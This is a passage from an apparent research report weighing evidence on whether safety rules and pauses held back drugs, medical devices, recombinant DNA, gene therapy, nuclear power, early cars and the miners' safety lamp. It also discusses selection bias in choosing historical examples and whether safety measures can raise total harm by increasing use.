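The most obvious objection to Peltzman is that the decline started before the law. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 but only 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. The economist Peter Temin added that the new rules took effect gradually, so they could not have caused the drop in the early 1960s. Peltzman had anticipated the objection, arguing that his equation explains the earlier fall and predicts a recovery, which never came. But an equation with three explanatory variables and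 only 15 years of data can forecast badly even if it fits the past well.

The FDA argued at first that the missing drugs were unimportant. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this, because most academic lists of important new drugs also showed a decline. Peltzman had found that hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association rated fewer than a tenth of new chemical entities as ineffective both before and after 1962.

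Nevertheless, when the FDA later reviewed about 3,440 medicines it had approved before 1962, it judged roughly 1,050 ineffective. The two findings are compatible because most products were not new chemicals. Companies had been introducing nearly 300 combinations and copies of existing drugs a year, and this number fell by about two-thirds after the law. Patients probably lost little from much of that decline.

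The FDA next argued that fewer new drugs were appearing because researchers had already made the easy discoveries. Its commissioner pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in Britain, France and Germany. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, thought that thalidomide alone would have made doctors and companies more cautious, even if the FDA had done nothing.

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to test these explanations. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. British and American scientists faced the same shortage of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had harmed many more children in Britain than in the United States. If these causes explained the American decline, British research should have declined about as much.

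American companies also sold their drugs in Britain, so a drug they abandoned because of American rules could be missing from both countries' counts of new drugs. The economists therefore counted only the drugs that each country's own industry had discovered, and divided that number by the industry's research spending. This measure probably still understates the effect of the American law, since British companies also developed drugs with American customers in mind.

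According to Katz, they concluded that the 1962 amendments were the main but not the only cause of the American decline. This seems more believable than Peltzman's claim that the law caused all of it, but such estimates are uncertain. In an earlier attempt to separate the causes, Martin Baily found in 1972 that regulation had more than tripled the research cost of a new drug and that a lack of easy discoveries had raised it further. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data to his model, the effect of scarcer discoveries disappeared.

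The number of new drugs also recovered without Congress repealing the requirement. The FDA approved an average of 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s. Katz's sources credit better biology and companies' growing experience with the rules. The estimated research cost per new drug kept rising, from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion in 2005, according to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*. The 1962 law can't explain that increase by itself.

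### Lighter rules for medical devices

Drug studies have to work with a law that applied to every new drug at once. Medical devices offer better comparisons because the FDA has moved some types to lighter rules while leaving similar ones alone. A law of 1976 led to three classes:

- Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and advance approval. In a survey of mostly young companies, this cost $75 million on average.
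- The maker of a Class II device normally has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The same survey put the average cost at $24 million, with a delay of ten months.
- Class I devices generally need no review, and the maker only has to register its factory.

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, compared device types that changed class with similar types that did not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused what followed.

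| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up by about 62%, but not clearly in Rogers's preferred comparison |
| Firms new to the field | Up by 600% | Up by 72% |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down by 32% |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down by 61–71% |

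The 600 per cent increase started from a base of only one new firm per device type every ten years. Small firms and those with little FDA experience responded most, which fits the view that the old rules had favoured established companies.

Rogers attributes the more surprising result, the fall in injuries, mainly to liability. A company that had complied with Class II rules could often use that as a defence in court, but it lost this defence when its device moved to Class I. Injuries fell most for devices made by large companies, which had more money to lose than small ones that could go bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated some devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and their safety did not improve. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had replaced the review, and that removing the review alone would not have made devices safer.

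Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, offers another explanation. Because a Class II device has to resemble an older one, its maker may avoid new technology even when it is safer. That could have contributed, but it doesn't explain why the 2015 change had no effect on safety.

More firms entered the market after the FDA moved these devices from Class III to Class II, whereas lighter rules should have driven firms away if approval had been creating most of the demand. But doctors had used these types of device for years and knew how they failed, so they learned little from a certificate. The change also made certification cheaper without removing it. The FDA had chosen devices that it considered relatively safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it stopped reviewing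 unfamiliar ones.

Rogers also found that the effect varied with a technology's age. Moving a device from Class III to Class II tended to make its reported accidents more serious if the technology was less than about 30 years old, and less serious if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing age was about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines that Rogers fitted to the results for different device types, but they support the idea that advance review is most useful while people are still learning how a product can fail.

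### When is approval worth its cost?

The number of customers matters as much as the quality of the product, because most of the cost of a trial is fixed. Suppose the prices in the earlier example are in dollars and testing a good drug costs $100 million. If the company expects to sell 5 million treatments, certification costs $20 per treatment and the drug reaches the market. If it expects to sell 2 million, certification costs $50 per treatment and the company abandons an equally good drug.

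Peltzman found signs that new drugs shifted toward larger markets after 1962. The typical important new drug entered a category with 3.5 per cent of all prescriptions, up from 1.8 per cent before 1962. Congress tried to help patients with rare diseases through the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gives a company seven years without direct competition if its drug treats a condition that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

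Delay is a separate problem, and regulators can often reduce it without accepting weaker evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The median review of a standard drug application fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In 2020 companies tested COVID-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of people and made doses before anyone knew the results. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of the vaccines had unprecedented net benefits.

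A government can also certify some drugs without banning the rest. Before 1963, a British company could sell a new drug without a safety review. A National Health Service committee then assessed the drug's uses and reported its findings to doctors, and the service could discourage them from prescribing drugs of "unproven value". This avoids the risk in the earlier example that an expensive compulsory test destroys a working market. But the committee assessed the drug after patients had started taking it, which was too late for the British children whom thalidomide harmed. A compulsory test is easier to justify when a mistake would cause severe and permanent harm.

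Approval can place an unfair share of the cost on whoever goes first, even when it is worthwhile. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of applications for high-risk medical devices. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the first device of its kind spent about 34 per cent longer in approval than the second. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies, which find it harder to wait for income, were less likely to go first.

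Stern found that the delay had little to do with how new the technology was. It fell when the FDA published clear guidelines on what evidence it wanted. Much of the extra time therefore seems to have been spent working out how to judge the device, and later companies benefited from that work without contributing to it. Publishing guidelines early would reduce the burden on the first company, which would still have to prove that its device is safe.

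## When did pauses, strict rules or accidents hold a technology back?

The first medical device of a new kind may wait months longer for approval, but the rest of the industry carries on. In recombinant DNA, gene therapy and nuclear power, scientists or regulators have stopped work across much of the field, so these cases are better tests of whether caution can hold back a whole technology.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

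In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. If they put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copied it each time it divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

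In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, acting as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter calling for a wider pause. They asked colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, and other work continued. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* incorrectly describes the result as a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

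About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Those at the meeting recommended that nobody attempt the most dangerous experiments yet.

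The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its federal funding, but private companies did not have to follow them.

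The NIH guidelines delayed some teams in the race to make human insulin in bacteria and gave an advantage to one method. In 1977 a team in San Francisco destroyed its first copies of the rat insulin gene because it had made them with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on human DNA to a military laboratory in England to get P4 security, but the experiment failed because of contamination. The company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently than DNA from human cells, and won the race. American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, so a product still reached patients eight years after the moratorium.

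NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, after experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very hard to make dangerous. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special federal approval, but AI Impacts points out that the rules never became as loose as they had been before 1974.

### Did the pause prevent a harsher law?

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. None of the bills became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because new evidence made the research look less dangerous.

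The existing guidelines also gave Congress a reason not to legislate. But the moratorium had itself helped to alarm the public. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the fears were groundless.

Britain is a rough comparison. British scientists observed the same moratorium, yet in 1978 their government passed regulations that required laboratories to notify it of such work. A voluntary pause therefore doesn't guarantee that a government won't regulate, although the British rules were fairly light and don't show that the pause failed. In the United States, the detailed guidelines and the reassuring evidence probably did more than the pause itself to prevent a federal law.

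### Cambridge halts the research, then licenses it

Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, one level below the most secure, P4, set off a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 research in the city. It later extended the halt.

The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer. None of them did recombinant DNA research. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed, and in February 1977 it passed the first American city law on recombinant DNA, which applied the guidelines to everyone in Cambridge, including companies. In 1981 the council added a permit system for commercial work, and the biotechnology company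 Biogen, which a Harvard professor had helped to found, opened a laboratory there soon afterwards.

Supporters of the ordinance say that its clear rules drew companies to Cambridge. This is plausible because a company that met the published conditions had much less reason to fear that angry neighbours would shut its laboratory. In nearby Somerville, which had no such system, residents objected to a laboratory that another new company, Genetics Institute, wanted to open, and the company went to Boston instead.

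But companies had other reasons to choose Cambridge. Many of the scientists who founded them worked at Harvard or MIT, and there was vacant industrial land beside MIT. Genentech and its neighbours in South San Francisco built an equally important cluster without a comparable city licence. The ordinance probably helped companies that already wanted to be near the two universities, mainly by removing the threat of another moratorium, but there is little evidence that it attracted companies that would otherwise have gone to California.

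### Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy puts a working gene into a patient's cells, usually using a disabled virus to carry it. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that prevented his body from clearing ammonia properly. Diet and drugs controlled it. In September 1999 he received the virus as a volunteer in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. It set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

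The researchers had broken existing rules. According to the FDA, Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for him to take part, and the team had not properly reported serious reactions in earlier volunteers. The consent form also did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human gene therapy trials at the university's institute. NIH found that researchers using the same type of virus elsewhere had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

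The number of new trials fell, but the field didn't collapse. The Journal of Gene Medicine's worldwide register lists roughly 115 new trials in 1999, 95 in 2000 and 85 in 2003. The yearly number didn't clearly exceed the 1999 level until the 2010s. Investors also pulled out, but biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000, six months after Gelsinger's death, so it's hard to tell how much of the lost funding was due to the accident.

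A second setback followed in 2002. Doctors in Paris had used gene therapy to give working immune systems to children born without them, and some of the children developed leukaemia. The virus used to deliver the therapy had inserted itself near a gene that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA temporarily stopped more than two dozen American trials that used similar viruses. Some of the slowdown after 1999 therefore came from a different danger, which better reporting at Pennsylvania would not have revealed.

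China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and the European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012. The FDA first approved one for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died. His death can't explain the whole delay, because an NIH panel had already concluded in 1995 that researchers were overselling the field and that nobody had yet clearly shown that any gene therapy worked. Patients probably lost a few years of trials of a technology that might still not have worked.

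The accident also changed what researchers worked on. Many moved to adeno-associated virus, which usually provokes a milder immune reaction. James Wilson, who had run the institute at Pennsylvania, led a laboratory that discovered new forms of this virus in the early 2000s. One of them carries the gene in a spinal muscular atrophy treatment that the FDA approved in 2019. Other laboratories had been testing adeno-associated virus before 1999, so the accident probably sped up the change rather than causing it.

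The Gelsinger case is fairly strong evidence that safety can help a field progress by avoiding backlash. Existing rules should have kept Gelsinger out of the trial, and following them would have spared other researchers much of the damage that followed his death.

### Why did reactors become so expensive?

Researchers usually compare nuclear plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) gives figures for three countries in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

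| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, rising to nearly $11,000 for the dearest plants finished after 1979 | 40–60 months for plants finished in the 1960s, often 150–200 by the late 1970s |
| France | A modest rise, mainly when builders moved to more complex designs | Typically 65–90 months for the standard 900-megawatt series |
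| South Korea | $3,500 for a reactor begun in 1972, $1,690 for two begun in 1997, about $1,760–2,060 for those begun in 2008–2013 | About 50–58 months, then 72–79 for the latest group |

Most of these cost figures come from a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. Two of them worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. According to the institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the study found no inherent tendency for nuclear costs to rise. If that's right, different American policy could have kept reactors cheap.

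Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. If a company spends an overnight cost *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at rate *r*, its total cost by completion is:

*C* × (*e*^(*rT*) − 1) / *rT*

Interest at 8 per cent during construction adds about 23 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 68 per cent to one that takes twelve. The American plants that took longest therefore cost even more than the table shows.

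Koomey and colleagues also question the French and Korean figures. They add engineering, start-up costs and interest to the €73 billion that France's audit office gave as the construction cost of the country's reactors, and get €106 billion. For a fleet of about 63 gigawatts, that raises the cost from roughly €1,200 to €1,700 per kilowatt. The South Korean costs come from the state utility that built the plants, and nobody has independently audited them. Some of the latest Korean delays followed a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts, which is a reason for caution in citing the Korean programme as proof that safe reactors can be cheap.

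The French correction doesn't remove the gap with the most expensive American plants. But Koomey and colleagues point out that even the original figures show costs rising in almost every country from the 1970s. American rules can't explain all of those increases.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules?

In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus identifies two jumps in costs, each after a major change in the rules.

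In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had to examine the environmental effects of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland much more thoroughly. Regulators stopped licensing reactors for about two years while they rewrote their rules. Nordhaus reports that reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 per cent more. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count Pielke cites. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to meet new requirements.

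The second jump followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspended licensing and then imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on plants under construction. Reactors that were under construction at the time and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

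But this comparison overstates the effect of the accident. Suppose two companies began similar reactors in 1972, and one opened on schedule in 1978 while the other ran into trouble and opened in 1984. The first counts as "before" and the second as "after", so the later group contains disproportionately many projects that were already going badly. The new rules also didn't make long delays inevitable. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was under construction during the accident, but it took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

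Reactor costs were also rising quickly before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute reports a 190 per cent increase among reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Regulations from the early 1970s could explain part of this, but builders were also moving to much larger reactors whose difficulties they had underestimated.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to find the causes of overruns by examining what builders spent money on. They first checked whether repeating a design made it cheaper. For the four most-used standard American designs, costs rose as builders built more plants, and in three of the four cases the first plant was the cheapest.

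They then divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. The government cost database they used attributes only some of these indirect costs to new safety rules, which led to redesign, rework and inspections. Site supervision would have been expensive on any badly run project.

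To get closer to the effect of safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to three main causes:

- About 30 per cent came from safety staff and inspections interfering with construction.
- About 40 per cent came from other declines in performance on site. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials.
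- About 30 per cent came from research and development, including changes to the building's design.

The 30 per cent for interference is probably too low an estimate of what safety added. A newer design uses natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, so operators have less to do, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues count this as research and development, although safety was one of its purposes. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so neither figure can be applied to a whole reactor.

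Safety rules were clearly an important cause of rising reactor costs, especially when regulators changed them during construction. The studies don't give a reliable estimate of the rules' share of the increase for a whole plant. We also can't work out what reactors would have cost without the rules by extending the early trend. AI Impacts fitted a line to American costs from 1963 to 1966 and found that it predicted implausibly cheap reactors by 2023.

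### What Three Mile Island changed

The accident released little radiation. The roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles of the plant received an average of about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to NRC figures that the Breakthrough Institute quotes. Long-term studies have found no detectable effect on public health.

The commercial damage was much greater. American companies started no new reactors for about three decades after Three Mile Island. But the accident worsened a decline that had already begun. Utilities had cancelled many projects because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and costs were rising. Koomey and colleagues calculate that 40 per cent of all American nuclear cancellations came before the accident.

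The long gap then became another cause of high costs. Georgia's Vogtle 3 and 4, the only American reactors both started and finished this century, cost about $35 billion. Pielke reports that the overruns came partly from an inexperienced workforce, late deliveries and components that repeatedly failed tests. The second reactor cost less than the first. A backlash can therefore keep a technology expensive long after the accident, because companies lose the people who knew how to build it.

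Slow reactor licensing may have improved safety somewhat. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that states with more liberal politics slowed licensing by intervening in it more often, and that reactors with longer licensing periods later had fewer minor safety incidents. The comparison adjusts for technical features, age and economic conditions. Serious accidents are too rare for this comparison to show whether the delays prevented any.

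### Running reactors more safely and for longer

New reactors became harder to build, but operators got much more electricity from their existing ones. Nine months after Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant using experienced staff from other plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* calls it a private regulatory bureaucracy that the industry pays for. INPO's first head was a retired admiral from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which had an excellent safety record.

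Operators had a strong financial reason to inspect each other. Under federal law, if one reactor causes a very expensive accident, the owners of all the others must help pay for it. Jack Devanney, a blogger and strong critic of the NRC, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. INPO membership is therefore a safety requirement in practice, although no law created INPO.

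The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) reports that the share of their maximum output that nuclear plants could supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to about 82 per cent. For a fleet of 100 equal reactors, that's like adding more than 20 new ones. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell over the same period, from 7.3 per plant for roughly each year of operation. In its account of itself in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO says that most plants now have none in a typical year, and that workers' total radiation dose and the industrial accident rate are both about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

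Safety and output can rise together here because good maintenance reduces emergency shutdowns, which are a warning sign and also lose the plant income. But every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that the NRC also increased its inspections after 1979, which in the late 1980s led to shutdowns of several years at plants it considered unsafe. INPO probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the NRC's.

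The sale of about half of American reactors, beginning in the late 1990s, provides a better test of whether commercial pressure harms safety. The buyers earned the market price for their electricity, so they lost more money from an idle reactor than utilities with regulated prices, which could usually pass their costs on to customers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners to keep their reactors running.

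*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept, which removes any national trend that affected both groups equally. In Hausman's summary, emergency shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in separate research that the sales raised output by about 10 percentage points.

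The safety improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it describes as problems with the data and methods in this kind of research. The effect on emergency shutdowns shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when only data from before 2008 were used. Together, the studies give only weak evidence that pressure for output made reactors safer, and no sign that it made them less safe.

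Hausman also warns that her data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result depends on a regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants. Without that power, an owner could earn more by running a reactor that needed repairs. The quality of inspection may matter too. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, estimate that doubling inspectors' experience raises scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points and saves the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. That saving is very large for such a small improvement in scores, so the estimate needs confirmation.

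### What the red flag law did to cars

Britain's red flag law is the most famous example of a rule that supposedly killed an industry. Parliament passed it in 1865 to control steam traction engines, which could weigh over 12 tons, frighten horses and damage roads. The law limited them to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

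Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his petrol car, but someone still had to walk 20 yards in front of the vehicle, and the speed limits remained. Cars weren't much use under these rules, which applied to them until 1896, because they couldn't go faster than the person walking ahead.

In Germany, Benz faced no law like Britain's, yet he had built only about 25 cars by 1893, so Britain missed little for most of this period. France was the leading manufacturer by the mid-1890s, and it had its own safety rules. From 1893 the Paris police tested drivers and limited cars to 12 kilometres per hour (about seven miles per hour) in the city. The British law probably did delay car makers for a few years around 1895, when French sales were starting to grow.

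The delay doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. As Crooked Timber notes, the wealthy people who owned and made the first cars soon formed a lobby that hastened the law's repeal. By 1913 British factories were making about 34,000 motor vehicles a year, compared with 45,000 in France. The law may have done more harm to steam-powered road transport, its actual target, but people who tell the story rarely consider what happened to it.

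### How people choose their examples

People who want stricter rules tend to cite aviation, while their opponents cite nuclear power. Both sides choose their examples knowing how they turned out, so even accurate accounts of each case can give a misleading picture overall.

Suppose there are 100 risky new technologies, and governments strictly regulate half of them from the start. Ten technologies in each half succeed, so the rules have made no difference to the success rate. A supporter of regulation can still cite the ten regulated successes, and an opponent can cite the 40 regulated failures. Neither would find that the rate was the same without counting all 100 technologies.

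In practice nobody has a list of all 100, because people forget technologies that failed early. For example, few debates about safety rules mention nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion before cancelling the programme in 1961, partly because the crew's shielding was too heavy. Many smaller projects ended with no public record, some because they were dangerous and others because investors feared a future ban.

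Forgetting failed technologies makes regulation look better than it is in one respect. A technology usually has to survive for some time before a government writes rules for it, so regulated technologies have already outlasted many others. Another bias makes regulation look worse. Governments tend to regulate the most dangerous technologies most strictly, and these might have struggled even without strict rules, just as hospital patients would be sicker than other people even if hospitals did them no harm.

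AI Impacts searched more systematically for evidence on whether a pause in AI development would lead to a burst of rapid catching up afterwards. It checked several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress for cases where an outside event had interrupted a trend. The only close match was the land speed record, which stalled during the Second World War and rose quickly in the 1960s once drivers could get jet engines. In most cases where progress paused, it resumed at a similar or slower rate.

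Drawing cases from these collections is better than choosing a few famous ones, but the collections leave out technologies that people abandoned early, because a technology needs a long series of measurements to be included. Many of the pauses also had technical causes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of regulation.

A fair sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every new type of machine or medicine that went on sale in certain years and could kill people. Researchers would keep the technologies that failed in the sample. They would record the date and strictness of each safety requirement separately from how widely the technology spread, so that knowing the outcome didn't influence how they classified the rules. Because dangerous technologies attract stricter rules, researchers would also need to compare each technology with a similar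 one, or with the same technology in a place that had different rules.

Of the cases so far, Rogers's study of medical devices comes closest to this, because it compared whole types of device instead of famous products. However, the FDA didn't choose those types at random.

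## Can a safety measure raise total harm by increasing use?

Wider use exposes more people to whatever danger a safety measure leaves behind, so total deaths can rise even as each use becomes safer. Faster adoption, which this report has so far counted as a success, can therefore increase total harm.

### The arithmetic

Total harm *H* is the amount of use *U* multiplied by the harm per unit of use *h*:

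*H* = *U* × *h*

If a measure cuts *h* by a share *r* and use grows by a factor *g*, total harm becomes *g*(1 − *r*) times what it was. It therefore rises if:

*g* > 1/(1 − *r*)

Suppose a measure cuts the harm per journey by 60 per cent. Total harm returns to its old level once people make 2.5 times as many journeys, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. If the number of journeys triples, total harm rises by 20 per cent, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. More effective measures take more growth to cancel. A 25 per cent increase in journeys cancels a 20 per cent cut in harm per journey, while cancelling a 90 per cent cut takes a tenfold increase.

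French coal mines killed fewer miners per ton in the late nineteenth century, but output grew enough to keep total deaths almost constant. Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that output rose from 18 million tons in 1885 to 33 million in 1903, while the number of miners killed each year hardly changed from 169 in 1885. Deaths per ton fell by about 45 per cent.

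These calculations compare two dates. To show whether the measure itself increased harm, *g* must be the ratio of use with the measure to use without it at the same date. If travel triples but would have doubled anyway, the measure multiplied travel by only 1.5. Total harm is then 20 per cent higher than at the start, but 40 per cent lower than it would have been without the measure.

### The miners' safety lamp

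Coal seams give off firedamp, a gas, mostly methane, that explodes if it mixes with air and meets a flame. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how the disaster led to a society for preventing mine accidents, which asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help in 1815. Davy tried lamps that drew in air through narrow tubes, then nested metal cylinders, and by the end of December had found that a cylinder of wire gauze worked as well. George Stephenson, the engineer at Killingworth colliery, developed another safety lamp in the same months, almost certainly independently.

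Firedamp could pass through the gauze of Davy's lamp and burn inside. When the flame reached the small holes in the gauze (about 784 per square inch in good gauze), the metal absorbed so much heat that the flame couldn't ignite the gas outside. The flame also grew taller and bluer when firedamp was present, which warned the miner.

Before the lamp, miners in gassy places used a steel mill, which gave a faint light by throwing off sparks. It was hard work to turn and could itself cause an explosion. The lamp cost five or six shillings, and mine owners in the north-east of England soon used it to work coal they had abandoned. Their miners normally left thick pillars of coal to support the roof, and removing these later was especially dangerous in gassy mines. With the lamp, they could remove many of them. Walker colliery, which had closed in 1811, reopened with Davy lamps in 1817.

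John Buddle, a leading mine manager and an early champion of the lamp, told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that it had reduced explosions, but that loss of life over 34 years had stayed "nearly about the same" because owners were now working mines they could not have worked without it (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*). In 1835 a House of Commons committee counted 447 deaths in Northumberland and Durham in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20 per cent.

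### How much was the lamp to blame?

James reports that the number of north-eastern miners killed per million tons of coal rose steeply until 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. Deaths per ton can fall while total deaths rise only if output grows faster than deaths, and shipments from the region's ports grew by only about a sixth between 1816 and 1829, from 3.0 to 3.5 million tons a year. The steep fall is therefore probably due in large part to the high death rate in the years just before the lamp. A comparison of the two 18-year periods would show a much smaller improvement, if any.

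Deaths had also been rising for decades. Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reproduces estimates that John Sykes made from newspaper reports in 1835. They cover all fatal mining accidents in the north-east, including floods and broken ropes.

| Years | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1770–1784 | 47 |
| 1785–1799 | 170 |
| 1800–1814 | 323 |
| 1815–1829 | 587 |

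Newspapers probably missed many of the early deaths, so the table exaggerates the long-term rise. About 130 of the 587 deaths in the last period happened in a flood and an explosion in May and June 1815, before the lamp existed. Excluding those two disasters, the last period had about 40 per cent more deaths than the one before it, which had 90 per cent more than the period before that. These figures are too rough to show that the lamp saved lives, but they give no sign that it made deaths rise faster.

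Many explosions started where miners weren't using the lamp. Miners had begun to blast coal with gunpowder at about the same time, and managers saw little point in replacing candles where the blast could ignite the gas anyway. An explosion at Wallsend colliery in June 1835 killed 102 people, 75 of them boys. The evidence suggested that a man had carried a naked light too close to a gassy part of the mine. Buddle had at least 1,000 Davy lamps in daily use and said he had never known one to cause an explosion. But he had a reputation to protect, and explosions often killed everyone who could have explained how they started.

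The lamp did have a serious defect. Davy himself showed in 1816 that a strong jet of gas could drive the flame through the gauze, and he recommended a shield. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports that the MP Thomas Burt raised the problem again in 1886, after an explosion killed 38 people at a colliery near Manchester. He cited official experiments that found the lamp "utterly unsafe" in air moving faster than six feet per second. Managers on the Tyne in the 1830s considered three feet per second a good current. A miner who walked into that current at four feet per second would have exposed his lamp to air moving at seven, which is over the limit. The lamp also gave only about a quarter as much light as a candle, so some miners unscrewed the top to see better.

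Poor ventilation was a more general problem. After an explosion in 1839, a committee in South Shields spent three years investigating mine accidents. The committee concluded that people had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and had comparatively neglected ventilation, according to The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843). At one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet wide supplied air to at least 70 miles of passages. Cost helps to explain why people favoured lamps over ventilation. Buddle knew of a new pit that had cost more than £30,000 with its machinery, enough to buy about 100,000 lamps.

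Some owners ventilated their mines much better. In 1835 about 5,000 cubic feet of air a minute passed through Wallsend, compared with 96,000 at Hetton, a large colliery further south. But faster air made an unshielded Davy lamp more dangerous, so a mine that improved its ventilation also needed a better lamp. Murray and Silvestre find that 60 per cent of British safety lamps were still Davys in 1868, although Belgium had required a sturdier design since 1851.

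They also compared the number of mechanical fans in French and Prussian mines in the late nineteenth century with deaths from firedamp, and found that more fans went with fewer deaths. They had no similar figures for lamps, so the study can't show whether fans or lamps mattered more.

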